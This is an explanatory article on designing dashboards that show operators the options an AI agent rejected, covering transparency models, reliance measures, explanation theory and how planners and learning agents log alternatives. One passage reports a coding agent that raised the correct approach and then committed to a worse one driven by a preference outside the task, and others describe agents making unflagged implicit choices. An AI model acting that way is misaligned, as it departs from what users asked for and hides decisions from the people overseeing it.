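# Designing operator dashboards that show rejected alternatives in AI-driven decisions

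## What a rejected alternative is and how its display is judged

A rejected alternative is an option that an automated agent evaluated but did not pick. Automated agents plan delivery routes, suggest diagnoses, write software and analyse data. In many of these jobs, a person supervises the work on a screen that usually shows only the option the agent picked. Dashboard designers have to decide whether to show rejected alternatives, how many, and with what explanation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on parts of this problem since the 1970s, when the machines were remotely controlled vehicles. Agents built on language models have made this problem larger, because a single task can now contain dozens of choices that nobody watched.

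### A drone with three routes

An agent has to reroute a drone carrying medical supplies and finds three routes. It adds one minute to each route's flight time for every percentage point of failure risk, then chooses the route with the lowest total.

| Route | Flight time | Chance of failed delivery | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 4% | 24 | chosen |
| B | 26 minutes | 1% | 27 | runner-up |
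| C | 17 minutes | – | – | ruled out: crosses closed airspace |

The operator is the person who supervises the agent and can accept, change or stop what it does. An agent is any system that chooses among actions and recommends them or carries them out, such as a route planner or a language model with access to tools like a web browser.

Route A is the chosen action. Route B is the runner-up, the rejected alternative that scored closest to the choice. Route C is a ruled-out option, which the agent eliminated for a stated reason, here a broken constraint. A deferred option is one the agent leaves open but does not pursue. An example would be landing the drone at a relay station to wait for the airspace to reopen, if the agent had noted that idea and taken it no further. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a workspace for reviewing long runs by research agents,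 where a tree marks each direction as pursued, deferred or ruled out.

Each kind of option gives the operator something different to check. An operator who sees that C was ruled out by an airspace closure can call air traffic control and ask whether the closure still holds. B shows the trade-off between time and safety, because it takes six minutes longer but lowers risk by three points.

Whether route A's shorter time justifies its extra risk depends on how many minutes one point of failure risk is worth. The agent set this rate at one minute, which is an implicit choice, a decision the agent made that its instructions didn't cover. If a point is worth *r* minutes, route A scores 20 + 4*r* and route B scores 26 + *r*, so A has the lower, winning score only when *r* is below 2. A wins by 24 to 27 at the agent's rate of 1, but B wins by 30 to 36 at a rate of 4. One minute may be about right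 for a box of bandages but is probably far too low for the last unit of a rare blood type, and a screen that reads "Route A, score 24" gives no hint of the difference. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) describes a similar problem from a study by Amershi and colleagues, in which a participant complained that a navigation app announced the "best route" without saying what made it best.

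*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap with two terms. A result is task-valid if it meets the task as stated, and user-valid if it also fits the person's own context and preferences. In the paper's example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent returns a price and the teacher confirms it against the website, but on the day the group owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every child was a resident of the state. Checking the price more carefully would not have helped, because the teacher didn't know that a non-resident price existed.

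Implicit choices are hard to show on a dashboard because the model may not have rejected any alternative. In one of the programming cases in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), a request for the n-th term of a sequence does not specify whether counting starts at zero or one, and the model picks one without noting the choice. Of 600 test suites that three models generated for tasks of this kind, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the competing readings. Mitsui also cites Richter and Papadakis, who found that models asked repeatedly for the same underspecified program tended to keep to one reading. In such a case the agent never weighed the other reading, so no log of its deliberations will contain it. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), several participants who used a tool that exposed a model's contributions said they had not realised how much it decided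 without instructions.

A rejected alternative can be better than the option the agent chose, and this is a large part of the reason to show it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines specification satisficing as considering an option that meets the requirement but committing to another that does not, and accepting it as good enough. An agent has considered an option if it has raised it. In one run, a coding agent first raised the correct approach, which was to apply new data only to the fields that had failed. It then committed to a different approach because of a preference that was not in the task.

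### What the operator knows, and how many options arrive

Transparency is the extent to which a display lets the operator see an agent's intent, reasons, expected outcomes and uncertainty. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) treat it as a property of the interface, to be judged by what the operator understands. They modelled it on situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

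For the drone operator, perception means noticing that the drone has left its planned path and is now on route A. Comprehension means understanding that A had the lowest total at a rate of one minute per point, and that a closure removed the fastest route. Projection means expecting arrival in about 20 minutes, with a 1-in-25 chance that the supplies do not arrive. An operator could do much of this without knowing that B exists. Knowing which options exist and how good each is relative to the others is called option awareness.

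Researchers have long asked how many options an operator should receive. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation, three of which concern options. The levels range from the human doing the whole job to the computer deciding even whether to tell the human anything. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce the 1978 wording, which differs slightly from the better-known version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

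| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version | On the drone operator's screen (2000 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Computer helps by determining the options | Computer offers all the options | A, B and C |
| 3 | Computer helps determine options and suggests one | Computer narrows them to a few | A and B |
| 4 | Computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take | Computer suggests one | A |

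From level 5 upward, the computer selects the action, and the levels differ in whether the human must approve it, has time to stop it, or is told about it afterwards. The definitions of these levels do not include showing the human the options the computer rejected. A dashboard of rejected alternatives in effect adds the content of level 2 or 3 to a system that runs at level 4 or above.

Designers still use these steps. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined 36 papers on data-analysis tools in which person and software share the lead. In 20 of those papers, the software offers a few options instead of the full set. The scale is less well regarded as a guide to design. Tsamados and colleagues point out that nobody has given proper guidance on fitting it to a particular context, and that even its originators have become somewhat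 less attached to it. It is still a convenient way to describe how much choice the operator is given.

### Measuring the effect of a display

The simplest measure is how often operators accept the agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. A study needs to count both, because a display that only makes operators more suspicious will lower overreliance but raise underreliance. Many studies report only one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by behaviour and found that 13 used overreliance as a metric and 8 used underreliance.

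Researchers also cannot tell from final decisions alone whether the advice had any effect. If an operator would have sent the drone along route A anyway, they did not rely on the agent when it recommended that route. So in 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a decision, saw the advice, and could then revise their decision. The informative cases are those in which either the participant's first decision or the advice was right, but not both.

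| First decision | Agent's advice | Final decision | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct reliance on the agent |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |

The table gives two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person whose first decision was wrong switches to the right answer after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often a person whose first decision was right keeps it after receiving wrong advice.

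When there are more than two options, an operator can override a wrong recommendation from the automation and still choose a wrong replacement. Chen and colleagues give this outcome its own row in their matrix. That row would include an operator who has good reason to doubt route A but sends the drone through closed airspace instead.

All of these counts need a standard of what is right, which can be hard to set, as the drone case shows. If the operator considers a point of failure risk worth four minutes, accepting route A is overreliance even though the agent's arithmetic is right, because the advice does not fit the operator's needs. An experimenter who never asks about those needs will score the decision as correct.

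When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. The weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (agent's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the operator guesses that route A will take 30 minutes, sees the agent's estimate of 20, and settles on 24. The weight the operator gave the advice is (24 − 30) ÷ (20 − 30), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means the operator adopted it. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it does not show whether changing the estimate was wise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use it to measure overreliance by controlling the advice. Their baseline participants see a single data analysis with an extreme result, chosen from a range of defensible analyses, so a high weight means the participant has anchored on one analysis among many.

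Situation awareness is measured by asking operators questions rather than by observing their choices. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the current situation. In the drone example, the questions might be which route the drone is on, why it avoided C, and when it will arrive. To test a display of alternatives, one would add a question about the runner-up. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a *Human Factors* review of fourteen earlier reviews, counted 38 different tools for measuring awareness and found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, but also found concerns about its usability. The method is hard to use outside simulations, since nobody can freeze a drone in flight. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) note this limit in *Physiological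 measurement of situation awareness* and tested recordings of brain activity as a substitute.

Response time runs from when the display appears to when the operator acts. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a slow operator may be thinking carefully or may be lost. In the drone case, at four minutes per point, switching from A to B gains six minutes. If the drone hovers while the operator reads, a display that takes seven minutes to understand uses more time than the switch can gain.

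Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The original procedure weights the six ratings by how much each mattered to the task, though many researchers just average them. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display shows more information, because the operator has more to read, so experimenters tend to report workload alongside accuracy.

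### Why trust and preference ratings do not settle the matter

Many studies also ask people how far they trust a system, or which version of a display they prefer. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may highly trust a system that shares their opinions, including the mistaken ones. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to increase with transparency, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. If showing route B reveals that the agent has been giving too little weight to failure, the display is working as intended when the operator's trust falls.

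People are also poor at judging what influenced them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) read AI summaries alongside other users' reviews, and most said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it so, and it swayed some who had marked it unhelpful. Favourable ratings of displays that show alternatives should therefore be read with caution. The 14 researchers who tried Atlas reported a clearer view of the agent's decisions and a lower workload than with a standard chat workspace. Their reports are good evidence of how the work felt, but do not show whether they caught more of the agent's bad decisions.

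Better situation awareness and a lighter workload do not guarantee better results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people did a simulated control task at several levels of automation. When the computer took over choosing among options, workload fell and situation awareness rose, but the person and system together performed only slightly better.

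Behavioural measures can also miss a design's effect on how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared designs that recommend an answer with designs that help people test hypotheses, and found equal performance. But the recommendations shifted people's decision thresholds, making them readier to say yes, and only people who received recommendations changed their thresholds as they kept using the system. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no steadier than anyone else's.

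## Theories of why seeing other options should help or hurt

Theories of human decision-making conflict on whether it helps to show a drone operator the routes an AI agent rejected. Some predict that the operator will catch more of the agent's mistakes, because a choice is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. Others predict that the extra routes will use up time and attention, and that an experienced operator won't compare them anyway.

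### Alternatives as part of the agent's reasoning

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model matches each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to a kind of information about the agent. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and plans to do. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

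Rejected alternatives appear mainly at level 2, where Chen and colleagues list "trade-offs between alternatives" alongside constraints, risk and resource limits. For the drone, level 1 is a line on a map showing route A. Level 2 includes the closure that ruled out route C, and the six minutes and three points of risk that separate A from B. Level 3 is the forecast for A, but the operator can't weigh the trade-off without the same forecast for B. A useful display of the runner-up therefore needs information from levels 2 and 3.

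Chen and colleagues cite a display that Kilgore and Voshell proposed for a planner that assigns unmanned vehicles to tasks. A larger icon marks a vehicle that can arrive sooner, and a more opaque icon marks one that is better equipped. An operator who wonders why the planner passed over the closest vehicle can see at a glance that it lacks the right equipment.

According to the model, operators who understand an agent's reasoning will trust it about as much as it deserves, so they will accept more of its right choices and fewer of its wrong ones. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes one way this could happen. An agent reports that its plan respects three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that the third doesn't matter, and tells the agent to ignore it. A drone operator who has just heard that the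 airspace on route C is open again could likewise tell the agent to ignore the closure. In both cases the operator has information that the agent lacks, and the display shows which constraint it affects.

The SAT levels are independent of each other, unlike Endsley's, where each builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues accept that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). A display limited to those levels would leave out most of the information about alternatives, so the model does not imply that every display should include them.

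### Option awareness

Drury, Klein and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation and Indiana University give alternatives a much larger role. In *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, they argue that knowing the facts of a situation is necessary for a good decision but not enough to determine which option to prefer. They separate the situation space, which holds those facts, from the decision space, which holds the options and their likely results. Most software for emergency responders covers only the situation space.

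Option awareness has three levels. At level 1, a person sees which option is most robust, meaning it gives acceptable results across the widest range of plausible conditions. At level 2, they understand which conditions make each option turn out well or badly. At level 3, they can use that understanding to improve an option or create a new one.

To support level 1, the group runs a simulation many times for each option, varying things the decision-maker can't control, such as traffic or the size of a fire. A chart then shows the spread of costs, which a single score per option would hide. In one example, responders can send between zero and five fire trucks, and sending one truck has the lowest median, best-case and worst-case costs. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) gives a harder example with three options whose average costs are equal. A cautious decision-maker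 might choose the second because its worst case is the mildest, while someone who can prevent the first option's worst case might reasonably choose that one instead.

Level 3 is the most ambitious. Suppose the drone operator learns that gusts over one ridge cause three of route A's four points of risk, and that flying around the ridge adds two minutes. The new route takes 22 minutes with a 1% risk. It beats B outright, and it also beats A, scoring 23 to A's 24 at the agent's rate of one minute per point of risk. The operator has found a better route than any the agent considered, which they could not have done from a list of scores.

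The group predicts that people who can compare options side by side will decide faster and better, because the computer does work they would otherwise do in their heads. Its own experiments with emergency scenarios support this. But the simulation must be accurate. If it underestimates the wind on route B, for example, the operator will see a clear but false comparison.

### Why this and not that?

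An operator who asks "why route A?" often has another route in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Philosophers call what happened the fact and what the person expected the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, and a good answer for one foil can be useless for another. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. Likewise, "the airspace on route C is closed" answers a drone operator who expected route C but doesn't help one who expected route B.

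The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with software that labels a photograph as a crow. Someone who asks why it didn't say magpie learns nothing from hearing about a beak and feathers, because magpies have those too. The magpie's white colouring is a better answer. The theory predicts that a short statement of differences will be easier to use than a full account of the choice. For routes A and B, that statement is "six minutes faster, three points riskier", and the dashboard can omit everything the two routes share.

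A dashboard may show the wrong foil, because the foil depends on what the operator has in mind. Designers who always compare A with the runner-up, B, are guessing that the operator expected B. It is a fair guess, since Lipton noted that sensible contrasts usually involve things with similar histories, but an operator who has flown route C every day for a month will expect C. Miller suggests asking people for their foil where possible and otherwise inferring it, for example from what would be normal in the situation. Some questions also compare two occasions. An operator who asks why the drone took A today but B yesterday needs yesterday's conditions, which a list of today's rejected routes does not contain.

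Some philosophers doubt that contrast deserves this special status. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" simply means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a combined fact. Lipton replied that answering this version would require a full explanation of both P and not Q, which is more than the person asked for. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's criticism that older theories of explanation could handle contrasts without a new one. Van Bouwel and Weber argued that questions asked out of curiosity may have no foil at all. Lim and Dey found in several studies of software that adapts to its surroundings that users do ask "why not?" questions. A display of rejected alternatives can answer some of these, so a dashboard designer doesn't need to settle the philosophical argument.

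### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) later criticised the way designers use contrastive explanation. The paper describes it as a form of persuasion, because the system gives reasons for its own recommendation and against all the alternatives. A drone operator would read that option A is faster than option B, but might never see a reason to doubt A.

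Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, usually makes no recommendation. It may filter out unlikely options, and then gives evidence for and against whichever ones the person wants to examine. In a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible conditions to three. For one of them, basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine the evidence for and against the other two. Miller predicts less overreliance and underreliance because there is no recommendation to follow or reject.

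Part of the argument rests on Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind didn't do much better. The best trainees formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. This is stronger support for showing the evidence against an option than for showing many options. On the drone dashboard, most of the benefit might come from a line showing that A is four times as likely to fail as B.

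Miller limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. In a first test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found more accurate decisions but slightly more underreliance.

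The full proposal suits only systems that wait for a decision, because an agent that is already flying route A can't withhold its choice. Miller also says that evaluative AI does not help people work out how much each outcome matters to those affected. It could list the minutes and the risk for every route, but the operator would still have to decide how much weight to give the risk.

### Experts who test one option at a time

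Much of the case against showing alternatives comes from research on firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed commanders about difficult incidents they had handled. (This is Gary A. Klein, not the Gary L. Klein who works on option awareness.) Of the 156 decision points in the study, fewer than 12% showed signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew the typical response.

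They built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. An expert recognises the kind of situation, thinks of the usual action, and imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, the expert acts, and if not, they consider the next idea. The model depends on the claim that experience makes the first option that comes to mind a plausible one. *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, calls this the model's most critical claim.

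Other researchers concluded that decision theory had wrongly focused on the moment of choice. In the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly describe a commander who sends crews into an apartment building to put out a fire in a laundry chute. When smoke pours from the eaves, the commander realises that the fire has reached the top floor, calls for a second unit and switches the crews to searching for residents. The important step was understanding what the smoke meant, although one could rewrite the episode as a choice from a list of five or six actions.

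If operators work this way, a list of alternatives will slow them down and they'll make little use of it. They would gain more from a display that helps them recognise the situation and check whether the proposed action will work. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that current support software is often designed for a step-by-step analysis that responders have no time to do.

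The evidence is limited because it comes from commanders' memories of past incidents, and people may forget a comparison that took two seconds. Recognition can fail when the situation only looks familiar. Kern and colleagues discuss the 2013 disaster in West, Texas, where firefighters began a conventional attack on what looked like an ordinary building fire. Ammonium nitrate stored at the site detonated and killed several of them.

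The model has a more basic problem when applied to an operator who supervises an agent. A commander's first idea is usually good because it comes from years of experience, whereas the drone operator's first idea comes from the agent. Route A succeeds 96% of the time, so an operator who imagines flying it will find that it works and will probably accept it. By testing only A, the operator never considers whether B would be better for this cargo. Klein's findings describe how experts choose on their own, but that doesn't mean they should check a machine's choice the same way.

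Supporters of showing more options accept much of Klein's description. Drury and colleagues agree that experts under pressure take the first satisfactory option and imagine several in turn only when the best isn't obvious. They reply that a chart can replace this slow process with a quick visual comparison. Miller also draws on Klein's later work, in which experts use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence on each.

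### Cognitive load and choice overload

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. Each extra route adds figures to read and comparisons to make. Three options give three possible pairs, while ten give 45. Some pairs are also harder to compare than others. If one route is both faster and safer than another, the comparison is quick, but A and B are each better on one measure, so the operator has to decide how much each measure matters. Comparing the recommended route with the runner-up will often be hard for this reason.

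Both sides appeal to cognitive load. Drury and colleagues want to reduce it by having the computer project the outcomes. Miller doubts that evaluative AI would impose less load than a recommendation, though it could impose less than no support. Kern and colleagues warn that systems full of raw data may increase the load. The predicted effect therefore depends on what the operator would do without the display. The display should make the task easier for someone who would have worked out other routes in their head, but it will make the task harder for someone who would have accepted route A without considering others.

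Choice overload is the idea that people with too many options choose worse, or avoid choosing. The best-known demonstration is a shop experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24.

Later research suggested that choice overload was much less general. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman replied in 2015 with a second meta-analysis, arguing that the average hid a real effect that appears when the options are complex, when the task is difficult, when people are unsure what they want, and when they aim to make a choice and not just to browse. The two analyses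 are compatible, because having more options may cause overload under those conditions without doing so reliably in general.

A drone operator could meet several of the conditions for choice overload with only a few routes on the screen, especially if they're short of time and don't know how much risk the cargo justifies. Unlike a shopper, the operator can't walk away without choosing. Drury and colleagues suggest that people with an overwhelming number of options may default to whichever is easiest to carry out. On a dashboard where the agent has already chosen, that means accepting the agent's choice. A long list of alternatives could then increase the overreliance it was meant to reduce. This is an extrapolation from consumer research, and it gives no reason to hide a single runner-up.

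### When the operator should switch routes

The runner-up is most useful to an operator who knows something the agent did not use. In the drone case, the operator might know what would happen if the delivery failed. If sending a replacement would delay treatment by 100 minutes, each percentage point of failure risk adds an average of one minute of delay. The agent used this rate for every delivery, in effect assuming that the clinic could replace any cargo in 100 minutes.

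Based on the earlier route scores, B is the better route once a point is worth more than two minutes. A point is worth exactly two minutes when a failure causes a 200-minute delay.

| Delay if the delivery fails | Value of one point of risk | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 1 minute | 24 | 27 | A, by 3 minutes |
| 200 minutes | 2 minutes | 28 | 28 | equal |
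| 24 hours | 14.4 minutes | 77.6 | 40.4 | B, by 37.2 minutes |

An operator who knows that the cargo is irreplaceable should switch to B, because no realistic delay figure for a failed delivery would be low enough to justify A. They only need to know which side of the switching point they are on, not the exact value of a point of risk. A dashboard could print the switching point: "B is better if a failed delivery is as bad as a delay of more than 3 hours 20 minutes." If the operator knows nothing about the cargo beyond what the agent used, seeing B gives them no reason to switch, and they may do so by mistake.

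### How often the agent has to be wrong

Whether a display is worth having depends on how many wrong choices it helps operators catch, how many right choices it leads them to overturn, and how long it takes to read. Theories in favour of showing more mostly concern catching wrong choices, while theories against mostly concern overturning right ones and reading time. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these three factors combine.

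Without the display, operators catch 20% of the agent's wrong choices and overturn 1% of its right ones. With it, they catch 50% and overturn 3%. "Catching" a wrong choice here means replacing it with a right one. If the agent is wrong in a share *p* of cases and both kinds of error cost the same, the display reduces errors when

0.30 × *p* > 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or 6.25%. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 decisions.

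| | Agent wrong in 10% of cases | Agent wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the display | 80 missed + 9 overturned = 89 | 24 missed + 9.7 overturned = 33.7 |
| Errors with the display | 50 missed + 27 overturned = 77 | 15 missed + 29.1 overturned = 44.1 |
| Change | 12 fewer | 10.4 more |

The same display helps with the weaker agent but hurts with the better one. When an agent is right 97% of the time, operators have so many correct choices to overturn that even a small increase in needless overrides outweighs the extra errors they catch. A display that worked well in testing could therefore become harmful after an upgrade to the agent, if operators kept behaving the same way.

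Reading the alternatives also takes time. At 20 extra seconds per decision, 1,000 decisions take about five and a half more hours. With the 10% agent, that is about 28 minutes of reading for each error avoided. With the 3% agent, operators read for just as long and end up with more errors.

In practice, the two kinds of error seldom do equal harm. Suppose each wrong choice by the agent sends a cargo that would take 24 hours to replace along A, which counts as 37.2 minutes of delay, and each needless override sends bandages along B, which counts as 3 minutes. A missed error then causes about 12 times as much delay as a needless override, and the break-even point falls from 6.25% to about 0.5%. But if the drone hovers while the operator reads, the 20 seconds of reading time also count as delay, and the break-even point rises to about 3.5%. Cutting the reading time to five seconds would lower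 it to about 1.3%.

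## Where the displayed alternatives come from and whether they are accurate

The calculations about when to switch routes assume that the figures on the screen are correct. If route B's score of 27 is a guess that software made after the decision, the operator is comparing A with a score the agent never computed. A faithful record is a displayed account of alternatives that matches what the system computed when it chose. How faithful the record can be depends mostly on the kind of agent, because some agents store every option they score and others leave only text.

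### Planners and optimisers

A search planner builds a route one leg at a time. It extends the most promising partial route and prunes, or abandons, any that can no longer beat the best complete route. It can log every partial route it explored, with the cost so far and the reason it stopped extending that route.

The logged total for a rejected route may be only a lower bound. Suppose the planner has finished route A, which totals 24, and has half-built a route along the coast. The coastal legs so far total 15, and the remaining distance will add at least 10. The planner drops the route because its total cannot be below 25, but the finished route might have totaled 26 or 60. A dashboard that prints "coastal route: 25" ranks it above B, although the planner never established that it was better. The log may also omit the true runner-up, since a planner that stops once it has proved A the best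 may never finish B. To find the runner-up, the planner has to keep searching after that point.

Logs of ruled-out options have a similar gap. A planner that stops checking a route at the first broken constraint will record that route C crosses closed airspace, but not that C also needs more battery than the drone has. An operator who gets the closure lifted will then find that C still can't be flown. The dashboard can prevent this by testing the remaining constraints before it displays a ruled-out route.

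An optimiser compares complete plans against a numerical goal, and many can return a set of plans instead of one. A near-optimal set contains every plan within some margin of the best. With a margin of 15%, the cut-off for the drone is 27.6, so B qualifies. But fifty versions of A with slightly wider turns might also qualify, and each would rank ahead of B. The designer has to require displayed plans to differ in some minimum way, such as using a different valley or landing site, or the runner-up will be a near-copy of the chosen plan.

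A non-dominated set contains every plan for which no other plan is better on one measure and at least as good on the rest. Suppose the drone has two more legal routes, D and E.

| Route | Flight time | Chance of failed delivery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 4% | non-dominated |
| D | 25 minutes | 3% | non-dominated |
| B | 26 minutes | 1% | non-dominated |
| E | 27 minutes | 2% | dominated by B |

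The operator can ignore E, because B is both faster and safer. But D is the safest route for cargo that must arrive within 25 minutes. If a point of risk is worth *r* minutes, D scores 25 + 3*r*, which beats A only when *r* is above 5 and beats B only when *r* is below 0.5. No value of *r* does both, so a tool that looks for alternatives by re-running the optimiser at different values of *r* will never list D.

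### Forcing the planner to use the other option

An operator may also ask about an option that isn't in any log. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer "why not B?" by making the planner use B and comparing the results. They first showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. In about 90% of the questions, people wanted to know why the plan did one thing and not another. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all.

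The software turns such a question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, and reruns the same planner. A separate program checks that the new plan is valid under the original problem, and the screen shows both plans side by side with their scores. For the drone, the constraint would be "use route B", and the new plan would score 27 instead of 24.

Comparing the plans can also reveal a reason that their durations alone would not. In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry store two pallets in about 20 minutes. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes in, although the pallet for it arrives near the end. A user asks why Tom doesn't prepare it at least eight minutes later. The plan re-solved with that delay takes 7.5 minutes longer, because Tom is then standing in front of the shelf when Jerry needs to reach it.

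A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way the user did not intend. When the constraint reversed the order of Jerry's two deliveries, the new plan gave one of them to Tom. Krarup and colleagues also warn that a plan may include the requested action and then immediately undo it. A drone planner told to include the first waypoint of route B could send the drone to that waypoint and then back to route A, and the operator would learn little about B from this detour.

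Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 randomly generated questions about standard planning problems. The median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. For 86 of the questions, the planner found no plan within its time limit, which was three minutes for all but one problem. Failing to find a plan in that time does not prove that none exists, so a dashboard should print "no plan found in three minutes" rather than "impossible".

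Some of the forced plans were better than the originals. In one hard freight problem, adding a constraint cut the plan's cost by about a third. The planner had not found the best plan the first time, and the constraint happened to lead it to a better one. The correct answer to "why not B?" here is that the planner missed it. A re-solved plan is therefore good evidence of what B would cost, but no evidence that the planner considered B. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

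### Simulating the action a learning agent did not take

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many of these agents estimate a value for every available action, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). This is the estimated total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then returning to the agent's usual behaviour, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent chooses by comparing these values, so it can log those of untaken actions without further computation. Agents that learn only the probability with which to take each action have no such values to log.

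The estimates are least reliable for actions the agent has seldom tried. Suppose the scores of individual flights vary with a standard deviation of 10. An average over 400 flights on route A has a standard error of 10 ÷ √400, or 0.5. An average over four flights on route B has a standard error of 5, which is larger than the gap of 3 between the routes. The agent therefore has little basis for preferring A, and it will learn little more about B if it keeps choosing A. The shortage of data is harder to see in agents built on neural networks, because they extrapolate from similar situations and do not keep a count for each action. A dashboard should show how many comparable flights each estimate is based on, if the developers can recover that number.

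A single value also doesn't show which types of reward the agent expects. Reward decomposition estimates each type separately, so the drone's display could have one bar for time and another for risk. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combines these bars with videos of what the untaken action would have led to.

The COViz method works with a simulated car on a multi-lane road. At each moment, the software saves the state of the simulation and forces the agent to take its second-best action. The agent then follows its own policy for a set number of steps, seven in the COViz studies. The software records this path, restores the saved state and continues with the action the agent preferred. A viewer sees both cars start from the same point.

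Most moments on a road are dull, so COViz ranks them by how much the forced action mattered:

importance = |*V*(state after the chosen path) − *V*(state after the forced path)|

Here *V* is the agent's own estimate of how good a situation is, so the ranking can miss important moments if the agent misjudges the situation that the forced action leads to.

COViz's main weakness is that it forces only one action. A car can reverse a lane change a second later, and when Amitai and colleagues picked moments by the gap between action values, the two paths were almost identical. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions instead. This is also necessary for the drone, since an agent forced to take only the first turn towards B may fly back to A. The method also needs an accurate simulator that the software can rewind.

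### Scores and prediction sets from a classifier

A classifier, such as software that names a skin condition from a photograph, scores each of its labels every time it runs and gives the highest-scoring one as its answer. A log of the other scores is therefore an accurate record of the alternatives it rejected. The scores look like probabilities, but answers scored at 90% might be right only 75% of the time.

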